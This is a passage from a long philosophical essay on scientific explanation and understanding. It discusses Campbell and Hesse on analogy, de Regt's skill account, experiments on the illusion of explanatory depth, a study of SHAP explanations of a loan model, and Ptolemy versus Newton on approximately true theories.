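Norman Campbell, an English physicist, replied to views like Duhem's in 1920. He argued that an analogy is an essential part of a theory, which physicists cannot throw away once the theory is complete. To show this he made up a theory that had none. It contains two constants, a and b, and two variable quantities, c and d, which are always equal. A "dictionary" connects these with things that a physicist can measure. For any piece of pure metal, (c² + d²)a is its electrical resistance R, and cd/b is its absolute temperature T. Since d equals c,

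R = 2ac² and T = c²/b, so R/T = 2ab.

Because 2ab is constant, the resistance of a pure metal must be proportional to its absolute temperature, which is roughly true. The deduction is valid, but nobody would say it explains anything. Campbell thought the kinetic theory of gases has the same logical form but does explain, because its particles are analogous to moving bodies whose laws we know. The encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)* points out that he gave analogy a smaller role in what he called mathematical theories, whose ideas closely match the quantities in the laws they explain.

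Campbell is right that his invented theory explains nothing, but the missing analogy may not be the reason. We can supply one by saying that c and d are the speeds of two equal wheels fixed to the same axle, which always turn together. The theory then has an analogy with familiar bodies and a known law, but it explains no more than before. Friedman's account explains this failure better. The theory yields only the law that Campbell designed it to yield, so anyone who accepts it has replaced one brute fact with another. The theory also fails to explain under the causal concept of explanation, because it does not describe what happens inside the metal when it warms up.

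### What an analogy contributes

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse staged a debate between a follower of Campbell and a follower of Duhem. She divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the properties we know the two things share, such as motion and impact in the case of billiard balls and gas molecules. The negative analogy consists of the properties we know belong to only one of them, such as the colour of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of the properties we cannot yet place in either group.

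The neutral analogy makes a model useful in research. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes a passage in which Hesse argues that we know more about the analogy than about the subject of the theory, so extending the analogy suggests ways to extend the theory. Maxwell's ether is a good example. The tension along the lines of force was part of the positive analogy from the start. It was an open question whether the medium was also elastic, and by supposing that it was, Maxwell arrived at the displacement current and the waves.

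This shows that models help in discovery and may even provide evidence, but not that they explain. When research is complete, every neutral property has turned out to be either positive or negative. We drop the negative ones, and we can state the positive ones as laws of the thing itself without mentioning the model. Textbooks now justify the displacement current by the conservation of electric charge, which does not depend on the model's wheels. Without the displacement current, Maxwell's equations would imply that charge could not build up anywhere, although it does on the plates of a capacitor.

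Hesse's follower of Campbell could answer that research is never complete, and that a theory nobody can extend to new cases is a poor one. Duhem also had a reply to this. In a section of *La théorie physique. Son objet, sa structure* (1906) on whether mechanical models lead to discoveries, he gave most of the credit to analogies between abstract theories, which need no mechanical models. Maxwell's case suggests that Duhem underrated mechanical models, but this argument is about how best to find theories, and resolving it would not settle what makes a theory explanatory.

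### Whether quantum theory needs a picture

By the 1920s few physicists still demanded mechanical models, as Kelvin had, but some made the weaker demand that a theory of the atom describe events in space and time. Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics of 1925 did not meet this demand. It gave up electron orbits and used large tables of numbers to calculate the frequencies and brightness of the light that atoms emit. Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics of 1926 gave the same results from an equation for waves. Schrödinger hoped that the electron was such a wave, vibrating around the nucleus somewhat like a violin string.

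Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics lacked *Anschaulichkeit*, which can mean either visualisability or intelligibility. In a passage quoted in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009), he argued that we cannot change our habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". Heisenberg answered in 1927 by redefining the word. He proposed that physicists understand a theory *anschaulich* when they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and know that the theory does not contradict itself.

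Schrödinger's waves soon proved hard to picture too. The wave for one electron has a value at each point of ordinary space, but the wave for the two electrons of a helium atom needs six coordinates, and the wave for ten electrons needs thirty. Physicists still took up wave mechanics with relief, because they had used similar equations for years and few had worked with matrices. The surviving images were partial. Dugas notes that the wave image accounts for interference and diffraction, and the particle image for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Physicists thus went on using incompatible pictures, as Duhem had accused the English of doing.

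Heisenberg's kind of understanding is possible without a picture. According to classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate its energy away and fall in. In quantum theory, the more narrowly an electron is confined, the more its momentum must vary, so its typical kinetic energy rises. Halving the size of a hydrogen atom makes this energy about four times as large, but only doubles the energy released by bringing the electron closer to the nucleus. Below a certain size, shrinking the atom further takes more energy than it releases, so the atom does not collapse. One can see this without solving any equation or picturing what the electron is doing.

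### Understanding as a skill

The philosopher Henk de Regt built on Heisenberg's proposal. His *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* (2001) argued that visualisation is a useful but not necessary tool for making a theory intelligible. He and Dennis Dieks then developed a general account in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, which circulated as de Regt and Dieks (2003) before it was published in 2005. De Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, presents the fullest version of the account.

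He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they value the qualities that make it easier for them to use. Familiarity is one such quality, and others are simplicity, visualisability and the description of causes or mechanisms. Which of them help depends on the scientists' skills. To test whether a theory is intelligible in this sense, de Regt and Dieks proposed a criterion:

- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without doing exact calculations.

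The criterion says "if" and not "only if", so a theory might be intelligible in some other way. A further criterion concerns the phenomenon that scientists want to understand:

- Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and is internally consistent.

De Regt says every explanation must, to some degree, agree with observation and be consistent, but scientists may weigh these two values differently in different cases. He does not require the theory to be true.

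On this account, familiarity matters because of what it enables someone to do. The billiard-ball picture of a gas helps because a physicist who knows how small hard bodies collide can tell at once that heating a gas in a closed box will raise its pressure. If the picture produced only a feeling of insight, it would add nothing to understanding. De Regt and colleagues also cite Scriven's argument that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since teachers test both in examinations.

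This answers some of Friedman's objections. Electromagnetic waves can explain reflection even though they are less familiar than mirrors, if physicists know how to work with the theory. Owning a refrigerator is also not enough to understand it. A refrigerator with its door open warms a closed kitchen, because it gives out all the heat it extracts plus the energy it draws from the mains. Someone who can use the theory of heat will see this, but many owners would expect the kitchen to cool. De Regt also agrees with Friedman that an explanation may start from facts that nobody can explain, since a physicist can use a law skilfully without knowing why it holds.

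Friedman's demand for objectivity is harder to meet, because de Regt and Dieks accept that what is intelligible changes over time. On their account, Maxwell's theory could be unintelligible to Kelvin and intelligible to a student thirty years later. This doesn't threaten objectivity if it concerns only understanding, which everyone agrees is something a person has. De Regt and colleagues describe explanation as a relation between what explains and what is explained, and understanding as a relation that also involves a person. Whether Kelvin could see the theory's consequences is then a matter of fact, like whether he could read Russian.

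But de Regt also argues that scientists cannot construct correct explanations without intelligible theories. A review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that he sometimes uses his criterion to decide whether something is an explanation at all. In the flagpole case, he accepts that the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole in some contexts. Friedman would surely have taken this as confirming his worry. The account is more plausible if another theory determines what explains what, and de Regt's criterion determines only who understands it. The reviewer suggests that de Regt could have taken this approach.

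Skill with a theory may not be enough for understanding. Richard Feynman was as skilled with quantum mechanics as anyone, and he said that nobody understands it. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), quotes the remark as a sign of how unclear the concept of understanding is. Feynman may have meant that physicists can use the theory without knowing what sort of world it describes. Mario Hubert's related criticism, in *Understanding Physics* (2021), is that de Regt's theory leaves out "what-questions". Someone can see why an atom does not collapse without being able to say what an electron is.

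### Skill with a false theory

Maxwell in 1862 seems to satisfy both of de Regt's criteria. He could see without calculation that starting a current in one wire would push the particles in the next wire backwards, and his account of induction agreed with observation. So the criteria imply that he understood induction by means of particles that do not exist. Many philosophers would deny this. Hubert cites J. D. Trout, who holds that genuine understanding depends on explanations that are correct or approximately correct. The reviewer adds that a just-so story, made up to fit the known facts, could apparently also meet the criteria.

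De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, replies that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave, so the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth. He argues that working scientists think of understanding in this way, and that requiring truth would rule out the idealised and fictional models they rely on. He and Victor Gijsbers have since extended this argument to discarded theories.

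The reply explains why it would be odd to say that Maxwell understood nothing about induction. He knew which changes would produce a current and in which direction it would flow. But he could have known this while being wrong about why it happens. The reply therefore seems to establish that he understood how currents behave, but leaves open whether he understood what produces them. The difference showed in cases Maxwell's model had not been built to fit. A physicist who took the ether seriously and reasoned skilfully from it would have expected Michelson and Morley to detect the earth's motion through it. De Regt can say that the ether theory disagreed with observation there and so gave no understanding of that experiment, but he would still have to allow that it gave understanding of induction, even though the physicist relied on the same nonexistent medium in both cases.

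## Zips, bicycles and refrigerators: experiments on the feeling of understanding

If understanding is a skill, as de Regt holds, people may feel that they understand something without having the skill. Friedman's remark about household appliances suggests something similar, but he did not test it. Psychologists have since asked people how well they understand everyday things and then tested that understanding. Their results matter for the familiarity account because zips and bicycles are so familiar.

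### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known of these experiments, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants first learned to rate their understanding of a mechanism on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated themselves on 48 items, including zips and can openers, and then wrote explanations of how four of the items work, showing how each step causes the next. After that they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. In several versions, participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

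Nearly everyone can say that a zip's slider joins two rows of teeth, but someone who has used zips every day since childhood may be unable to explain how. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider's channel brings the rows together at an angle, which opens the gaps between the teeth just enough for the opposite teeth to enter, and the teeth lock when the rows straighten.

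Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. To check whether it was just general overconfidence, they ran the same kind of test on other knowledge, such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films and how to cook pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the drop was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures, a difference that general overconfidence would not produce.

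Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion of understanding to features of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack. He and Rozenblit had proposed several. When we look at a device, we can often see how it works, and we mistake this for being able to remember it. If we can name a machine's main parts, we tend to assume we also know how each one works. A question about a capital city has one short answer, but it is hard to say what would complete an explanation of a machine, so we don't notice how much is missing. We also rarely have to explain such things to anyone. We make the first two mistakes easily with familiar objects, because we have often seen their parts and can name them.

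Other researchers have found the illusion too. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, with 48 in each group. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, compared people's confidence with their answers to multiple-choice questions. Over 70 per cent said they could explain climate change, but as few as 41 per cent chose the account that scientists most widely accept. There were three options, so a third would have been right by guessing.

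It is less clear why the ratings fall. The usual view is that writing an explanation of something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking people to explain one thing and rate another. After trying to explain how a zip works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Such effects appeared in all three preregistered studies, whatever people had explained. Noticing a gap in one's knowledge of zips cannot reveal a gap in one's knowledge of snow, so at least part of the drop must have another cause. Perhaps a failed explanation makes people more modest in general, in which case the size of the drop does not measure how far they had overestimated their understanding of a particular device.

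The first ratings may also be too high because people are thinking partly of how to use an object such as a zip, rather than how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale should have made this confusion less likely, but it may not have prevented it.

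Keil still sees some value in everyday understanding. He thinks people have a rough framework of expectations about how things work and are fairly good at relying on others who know more. I can use a zip for years without knowing how its teeth lock, as long as I can find a tailor to fix it. But people may mistake the tailor's knowledge for their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

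### Drawing a bicycle

Self-ratings alone cannot show whether someone understands a device. Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, therefore tested people's knowledge of the bicycle directly in experiments published in 2006. She gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing would not count against them.

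Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. For example, many people ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others joined the front wheel to the back wheel with a bar, which would make steering impossible. The table gives the percentage of people who made at least one such mistake.

| Group | Number tested | Drawing | Choosing a picture |
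|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people who rarely or never cycled | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| A similar group, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling enthusiasts, most of whom rode every week | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The hint did not help the second group. Lawson thinks this group made more errors largely because it had more women, who made more mistakes than men in all three groups. She could not establish why. Of all the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had even so learned to ride a bicycle and 45 per cent owned one. In a further experiment, some people made mistakes even with a real bicycle in front of them.

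This supports Friedman's claim that we can be familiar with things we don't understand. But the enthusiasts were the most familiar with bicycles and made far fewer mistakes, so familiarity and understanding did go together to some extent. The enthusiasts had probably learned from repairs, such as putting a chain back on, as well as from looking and riding, since people who join cycling clubs also tend to mend their bicycles.

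Lawson also asked people to rate their knowledge of how bicycles work, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group's average was 4.6 before the test and 4.5 after it, so making serious mistakes hardly affected their confidence. The ratings were a weak guide to what people knew. Those who gave higher ratings tended to make fewer mistakes, but the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.48 in size, so the ratings accounted for only 8 to 23 per cent of the variation in the number of mistakes.

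### How familiar terms produce a feeling of knowing

These experiments do not show that familiarity causes the feeling, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up with or without zips. They can, however, vary how familiar a question is. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had people practise unusual arithmetic problems until they knew some of the answers by heart. For each problem, people had to decide very quickly whether to recall the answer or work it out. Some new problems used the numbers from a well-practised one with a different operation, as if someone who had practised 23 × 17 were then shown 23 + 17. People tended to think they could recall the answers to these problems, although they had never learned them. Their feeling of knowing depended on how often they had seen the numbers.

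Bennett Schwartz and Janet Metcalfe separated the two influences more fully in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. They had people learn pairs of words, the first of which would later serve as a cue for the second. Some people had to produce the second word themselves during learning, and others only read it. Those who produced it were more likely to recall it later, but when they failed to recall a word, they were no more confident that they knew it than those who had only read it. The researchers had also made half of the cues more familiar by asking people beforehand how pleasant those words were. This strengthened the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall.

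The feeling is still useful in ordinary life. Reder had found earlier that people can judge whether they know the answer to a general-knowledge question faster than they can start to give the answer, and that these judgements are usually right. If the terms of a question are familiar, we have probably come across the answer as well. The feeling misleads when the terms are familiar but the answer is not, as happened when the operation was changed.

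Knowing a sum by heart is different from understanding a mechanism, so these results only suggest how a familiar explanans might produce a false sense of understanding. A person who hears that a gas is like a crowd of billiard balls recognises the balls and may mistake that recognition for understanding the gas. Familiarity can't be the only cause, though, because jargon can make people rate an explanation too highly even when researchers have invented the terms.

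### Whether the feeling is a guide to truth

The philosopher J. D. Trout used psychological evidence of this sort to argue that philosophers and scientists should stop treating the feeling of understanding as a sign of a good explanation. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) describes the feeling as a kind of confidence that a question has been adequately answered. He suspects that it lies behind the familiarity account, since an explanation that relates something to the familiar may seem good only because it feels right.

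He traces much of this confidence to two biases. One is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trip they asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. Three to six months later, 84 per cent showed the bias. Trout thinks explainers are in the same position, because they already know what happened and can easily come to believe that it had to happen.

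The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death and had them state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time, rather than the 99 per cent or so that those odds imply. At odds from 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Trout adds cases from history. Galen was satisfied that black bile caused melancholy, and Ptolemy saw no point in looking for the cause of falling once it was clear to him that the earth stood at the centre of the universe. Trout thinks such confidence does harm because people who feel that they understand stop looking for a better explanation.

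The evidence shows that people are much too confident, but not that their confidence is unrelated to truth, since in Trout's own figures the answers people were surest of were right more often. The questions were about facts, and Trout simply assumes that people are no better at judging their answers to "why" questions. Rozenblit and Keil's results, published the same year, suggest that they are worse.

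Stephen Grimm shares Trout's view that people can feel they understand something when they don't. In an example from Grimm (2005), *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, you open a refrigerator, find it dark and warm, and then notice that someone has unplugged it. You feel that you understand why it stopped working. But you would be wrong if a short circuit had broken it and someone had then pulled out the plug for fear of fire.

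Grimm nevertheless considers our ability to grasp how one thing depends on another conditionally reliable rather than unreliable. Whether it leads us to real connections depends largely on how good our existing beliefs are. Valid deduction is similar, since it guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. The alchemists went wrong because they reasoned from a false picture of matter, and on this view their ability to grasp connections may have been no worse than a modern chemist's.

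Trout could accept nearly all of this. He too says that the feeling is a valid cue only when a person has an accurate theory, but he concludes that only the accuracy matters and the feeling adds nothing. Grimm could answer that nobody calls deduction useless because it needs true premises. This is a fair defense of the ability to grasp connections but a weaker defense of the feeling, because an alchemist and a chemist may feel equally sure, and neither can tell from the feeling whose background beliefs are true.

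Conditional reliability also fits the alchemists better than it fits people who overrate their knowledge of zips. Many of those people had probably never worked out an explanation, and felt they could give one until somebody asked them to. They need not have reasoned from false beliefs about teeth and sliders.

De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note: Making sense of understanding*, rejects Trout's claim that understanding is irrelevant to scientific knowledge. By understanding, he means the skill of using a theory and not the feeling, so evidence that the feeling is unreliable does not count against him. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that, despite their dispute, both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions, although Trout regards it as an objective property of a person and de Regt thinks it varies with context.

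Overconfidence is still a practical problem for de Regt. Scientists who ask themselves whether they can see a theory's consequences may overrate their ability, just as Lawson's participants overrated their knowledge of bicycles. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues that the illusion may well affect scientists too. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies to the broader worry that all scientists must suffer from it because every explanation is incomplete. He argues that scientists can recognise this incompleteness by treating their explanations as provisional and trying to refute them. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data. Preregistration also helps against hindsight, because a written prediction stays the same after the result is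 known.

### Understanding an AI model's loan decisions

Critics of surrogate models say these models give people a false sense of understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether explanations of single AI decisions do this. Participants played private lenders using a model that estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a repayment. The model, a random forest, combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

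The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Starting from the average risk of 32 per cent, SHAP showed how much each fact raised or lowered a particular borrower's risk. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants saw a table of 16 borrowers, with facts that raised the risk shaded red and those that lowered it shaded blue. They could also look up other borrowers or invent one and see what the model predicted.

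Forty people took part on video calls with a researcher, and 107 did so online alone. Both groups explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict and then saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others. The online group also rated it after seeing the predictions without explanations.

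| Average rating after | Video calls (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better. By the end, 72 per cent of that group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, as did 63 per cent of the video group. The online group's average also fell below its level before they saw any explanation. Writing an account produced a clear drop in ratings only in the video group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it on average, against 7 in the online group. Most people online seem to have needed to see their mistakes before lowering their ratings.

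On average, participants in the video group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and those online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something about the model, though less than many thought. Chromik and colleagues suggest that people generalise too readily from a few explained decisions. A fact may matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another, depending on the rest of the application, and a table of separate contributions makes this easy to miss.

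All participants saw the explanations before taking the test, so the experiment does not show how they would have scored without them or whether the explanations helped. Six of the questions were also demanding, because they asked for the model's estimate to within a band of about 20 percentage points. People who chose the neighbouring band got no credit, although they may have had a fair idea of how the model behaved.

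Experiments like these can show that people's confidence differs from their performance on a test, but deciding whether the test measures understanding requires a theory of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil asked for a chain of causes, Lawson for the arrangement of parts, and Chromik and colleagues mainly for predictions. A good cyclist might fail Lawson's test and still know what happens when you change gear on a hill. Predictions are also an uncertain test. The seven facts that the loan model used had only 384 possible combinations of values. Someone with a list of the model's estimate for each combination could answer all eight questions correctly without knowing anything about how the 100 trees produced those estimates.

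## Ptolemy's and Newton's planets: whether an approximately correct theory explains

For about 1,400 years, astronomers may have been in a similar position to someone with a list of the loan model's estimates. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy could predict fairly well where the planets would appear in the sky, but he was wrong about how they move. Isaac Newton's theory of 1687 is also false, yet most people would say that it explains the planets' motions and that Ptolemy's does not. If an explanation can rest on claims that are only close to the truth, that closeness should help to account for this difference. In the dispute over AI, the philosopher Juan Durán appeals to Ptolemy, and Andrés Páez appeals to Newtonian mechanics.

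### Two accounts of Mars's backward motion

On most nights Mars is a little further east among the stars than it was the night before. Every 26 months or so it slows down, stops, moves west for about ten weeks and then turns east again. It does this around the time it is opposite the sun in the sky.

In Ptolemy's theory the earth stays still, and Mars travels around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a much larger circle with the earth near its middle. If the small circle has a radius of 1, the large one needs a radius of about 1.52. The centre of the small circle goes round the large one in 1.88 years. Mars goes round the small circle in the same direction, once a year as measured against the stars. Speed on a circle is proportional to radius divided by time, so the large circle carries Mars at 1.52/1.88, or 0.81, and the small circle gives it a speed of 1. On the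 far side of the small circle the speeds add up to 1.81. On the near side they oppose each other, and Mars moves backwards at 0.19.

In the sun-centred account that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, the earth circles the sun in one year, and Mars circles it in 1.88 years at 1.52 times the earth's distance. The earth regularly overtakes Mars on the inside. Mars then seems to move backwards against the stars, as a slower car does against distant hills when we pass it.

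The numbers are the same because the geometry is the same. An arrow from the earth to the sun, followed by another from the sun to Mars, leads from the earth to Mars. The first has length 1 and turns once a year, and the second has length 1.52 and turns once in 1.88 years. Ptolemy added the same arrows in the opposite order. His small circle is the earth's orbit, which he attributed to Mars.

But Ptolemy needed a one-year circle for Jupiter and another for Saturn as well, and he had to line up each of them with the sun. His theory gives no reason why three planets should all keep time with the sun. In the sun-centred account, the three circles reflect a single motion, the earth's. If the earth takes E years to go round the sun and an outer planet takes P years, the earth overtakes the planet every S years, where

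1/S = 1/E − 1/P.

With E equal to 1, this gives 780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter and 378 for Saturn, which are the intervals astronomers observe.

Planets also speed up and slow down along their orbits. To allow for this, Ptolemy moved the earth away from the centre of the large circle and chose a point equally far from the centre on the other side, later called the equant, from which the motion along the circle would look steady. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, show why this works so well. A planet actually moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Seen from the other, empty focus, its slowest angular speed is 1 − ε² times its fastest, where ε is the eccentricity, which measures how far apart the foci are. For Mars ε is 0.09, so the speed varies by less than 1 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent when seen from the sun.

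Johannes Kepler found that Ptolemy's theory placed Mars within 8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of its true position, about a quarter of the moon's width. This was good enough for ancient observations but not for the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's, which were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes. The errors are larger in a modern reconstruction, *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020), but stay within 30 arcminutes, and the model still gets the place and time of the backward motion right. Rushkin (2015) shows in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* that Ptolemy could have fitted the observations more closely by choosing other positions for the earth and the equant, and suggests that the better fit might have delayed Kepler's ellipses by some decades.

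### Newton's success and the 43 arcseconds

Newton explained Kepler's laws by a pull towards the sun that weakens with the square of the distance. According to one of these laws, the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To derive it, Newton treated the pull as a series of brief tugs. Between tugs the planet moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the line to the sun sweeps out a thin triangle. Without another tug, the planet would sweep out a second triangle of the same area in the same time, because both triangles would have equal bases and the same height. A tug towards the sun moves the far corner of the second triangle parallel to the side that joins the sun to the planet's position at the time of the tug, which leaves the triangle's area unchanged. The result holds for a pull of any strength, as long as it points at the sun. The weakening with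 the square of the distance makes the orbit an ellipse.

In Newton's theory the planets also pull on one another. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later studied Mercury. By modern figures, the long axis of its orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) a century against the stars. The pulls of the other planets account for about 532, leaving about 43 unexplained. Le Verrier suspected that the cause was unseen matter near the sun, perhaps another planet, but nobody found it.

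In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds a century. The theory has no force of gravity. Instead, mass curves space and time, and planets follow the straightest paths available. Newton's theory is strictly false, but its error for Mercury is small. That error takes about 1,100 years to reach 8 arcminutes, the gap between Ptolemy's position for Mars and its real position.

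Some of the laws that Newton explained are also false in this strict sense. One is Galileo's law, on which a falling body has constant acceleration. According to Newton, the acceleration depends on the distance from the centre of the earth. If R is the earth's radius, the acceleration on the ground exceeds that at a height h by a factor of

(R + h)²/R² = 1 + 2h/R + h²/R².

For a height of 100 metres, the last term is negligible and 2h/R is about 3 parts in 100,000. A stone takes about 4.5 seconds to fall that far in a vacuum, and the time given by Galileo's law is wrong by about 60 millionths of a second. But at 400 kilometres, roughly the height of the International Space Station, the acceleration is about 11 per cent lower than on the ground. Galileo's law is thus a good approximation only within a certain range of heights, and Newton's theory gives that range and the size of the error.

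Kepler's third law needs a similar correction, as Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, points out. Kepler thought that the square of a planet's period t, divided by the cube of half the length of its orbit a, was the same for every planet. From Newton's theory one obtains

t²/a³ = 4π²/G(M + m),

where G is a constant, M is the mass of the sun and m that of the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so it completes its twelve-year orbit about two days sooner than a very light planet would at the same distance. Karl Popper said of such cases that Newton's theory corrects the older laws while explaining them. Here the explanandum is false. If Newton's own theory is false as well, we also need to know whether a false explanans can explain anything.

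### Van Fraassen on explaining with false theories

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that saying a theory explains a fact does not imply that the theory is true. In his example, Newton explained the tides, but Newton's theory is not correct. We can assert both without contradicting ourselves, so "Newton explained the tides" cannot mean that Newton had a true theory that explained them. Nor was the theory true in Newton's day, because then it would still be true. Astronomers around 1900 could likewise agree that the theory explained many planetary motions, even though Mercury's motion seemed inconsistent with it.

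Another of his examples is the spectrum of hydrogen. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and several physicists had found formulas for these by studying the numbers. In Niels Bohr's theory of 1913, an electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in orbit n its energy is −E₀/n², where E₀ is a constant. When it drops from orbit n to a lower orbit m, the atom gives off light with energy E₀/m² − E₀/n². Dividing this by Planck's constant h gives the frequency:

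f = (E₀/h)(1/m² − 1/n²).

This has exactly the same form as the earlier formulas. An electron dropping from the third orbit to the second, for example, gives hydrogen's red line, at about 656 nanometres. Yet physicists gave up the idea of definite orbits in the 1920s.

For van Fraassen, the basic explanatory claim is that one fact explains another relative to a theory. The moon's pull explains the tides in Newton's theory, whatever we think of that theory. Saying that we *have* an explanation adds that the theory is acceptable. He thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything observable, not that it is true.

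Van Fraassen makes explanation depend on what the questioner wants to know, and a strange theory can meet that need as well as a familiar one. Mattioli and colleagues cite him for the view that explanation depends on familiarity, but his chapter on explanation mentions familiarity only in a quotation from Friedman, who rejects that view. Van Fraassen criticises Friedman's definition of explanation but does not defend familiarity there.

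Van Fraassen's evidence comes mostly from how people talk, and people also use "explain" for mere proposals. A detective may say that the butler's guilt would explain the missing key, and later find that the butler is innocent. Niiniluoto objects that van Fraassen describes only potential explanations, which would explain if their premises were true. Van Fraassen also quotes Darwin as allowing that a false theory could explain, but Darwin was arguing that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so well. Darwin therefore took explanatory success as evidence of truth, a view van Fraassen rejects.

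On this account, Ptolemy's theory explains Mars's backward motion, just as Newton's explains the tides. Van Fraassen rates an answer partly by how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and it rates highest on this if, together with the general theory, it implies what happened and rules the alternatives out. Ptolemy's circles do this for the question of why Mars moved west last month and not east. Astronomers no longer accept Ptolemy's theory, but they no longer accept Newton's as strictly adequate either. Van Fraassen could appeal to context, because Newton's theory provides an answer to someone who asks what keeps Mars in its orbit, and Ptolemy's circles provide none. This difference is real, but it makes Newton's advantage depend on which question someone asks.

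### Closeness to the truth

Hempel's truth requirement also fails to distinguish Ptolemy's theory from Newton's, since it excludes both. If an explanation must be true, nobody explained the tides before the twentieth century, and perhaps nobody has yet, because physicists may one day replace general relativity too. Hempel later accepted that Newton's theory gives approximate explanations of Galileo's and Kepler's laws. But this relaxes only the demand that the laws follow exactly from the theory, which still has to be true.

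A defender of the requirement could include the margin of error in the explanans. The planets do not accelerate towards the sun exactly as Newton's law requires, but they do so to within one part in a million, once we allow for the pulls of other bodies. But Mars also appears within a degree of where Ptolemy's circles put it, so stating the error turns a false prediction into a true one for either theory. It cannot do the same for Ptolemy's claim that the sun goes round a motionless earth, which Ross (2021) observes in *The Truth About Better Understanding?* is not even approximately true.

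Niiniluoto replaces Hempel's requirements with weaker ones. On his proposal, a theory explains some data if and only if:

- one can derive the data from the theory, at least approximately; and
- the theory is truthlike, meaning that it is close to the complete truth about some domain.

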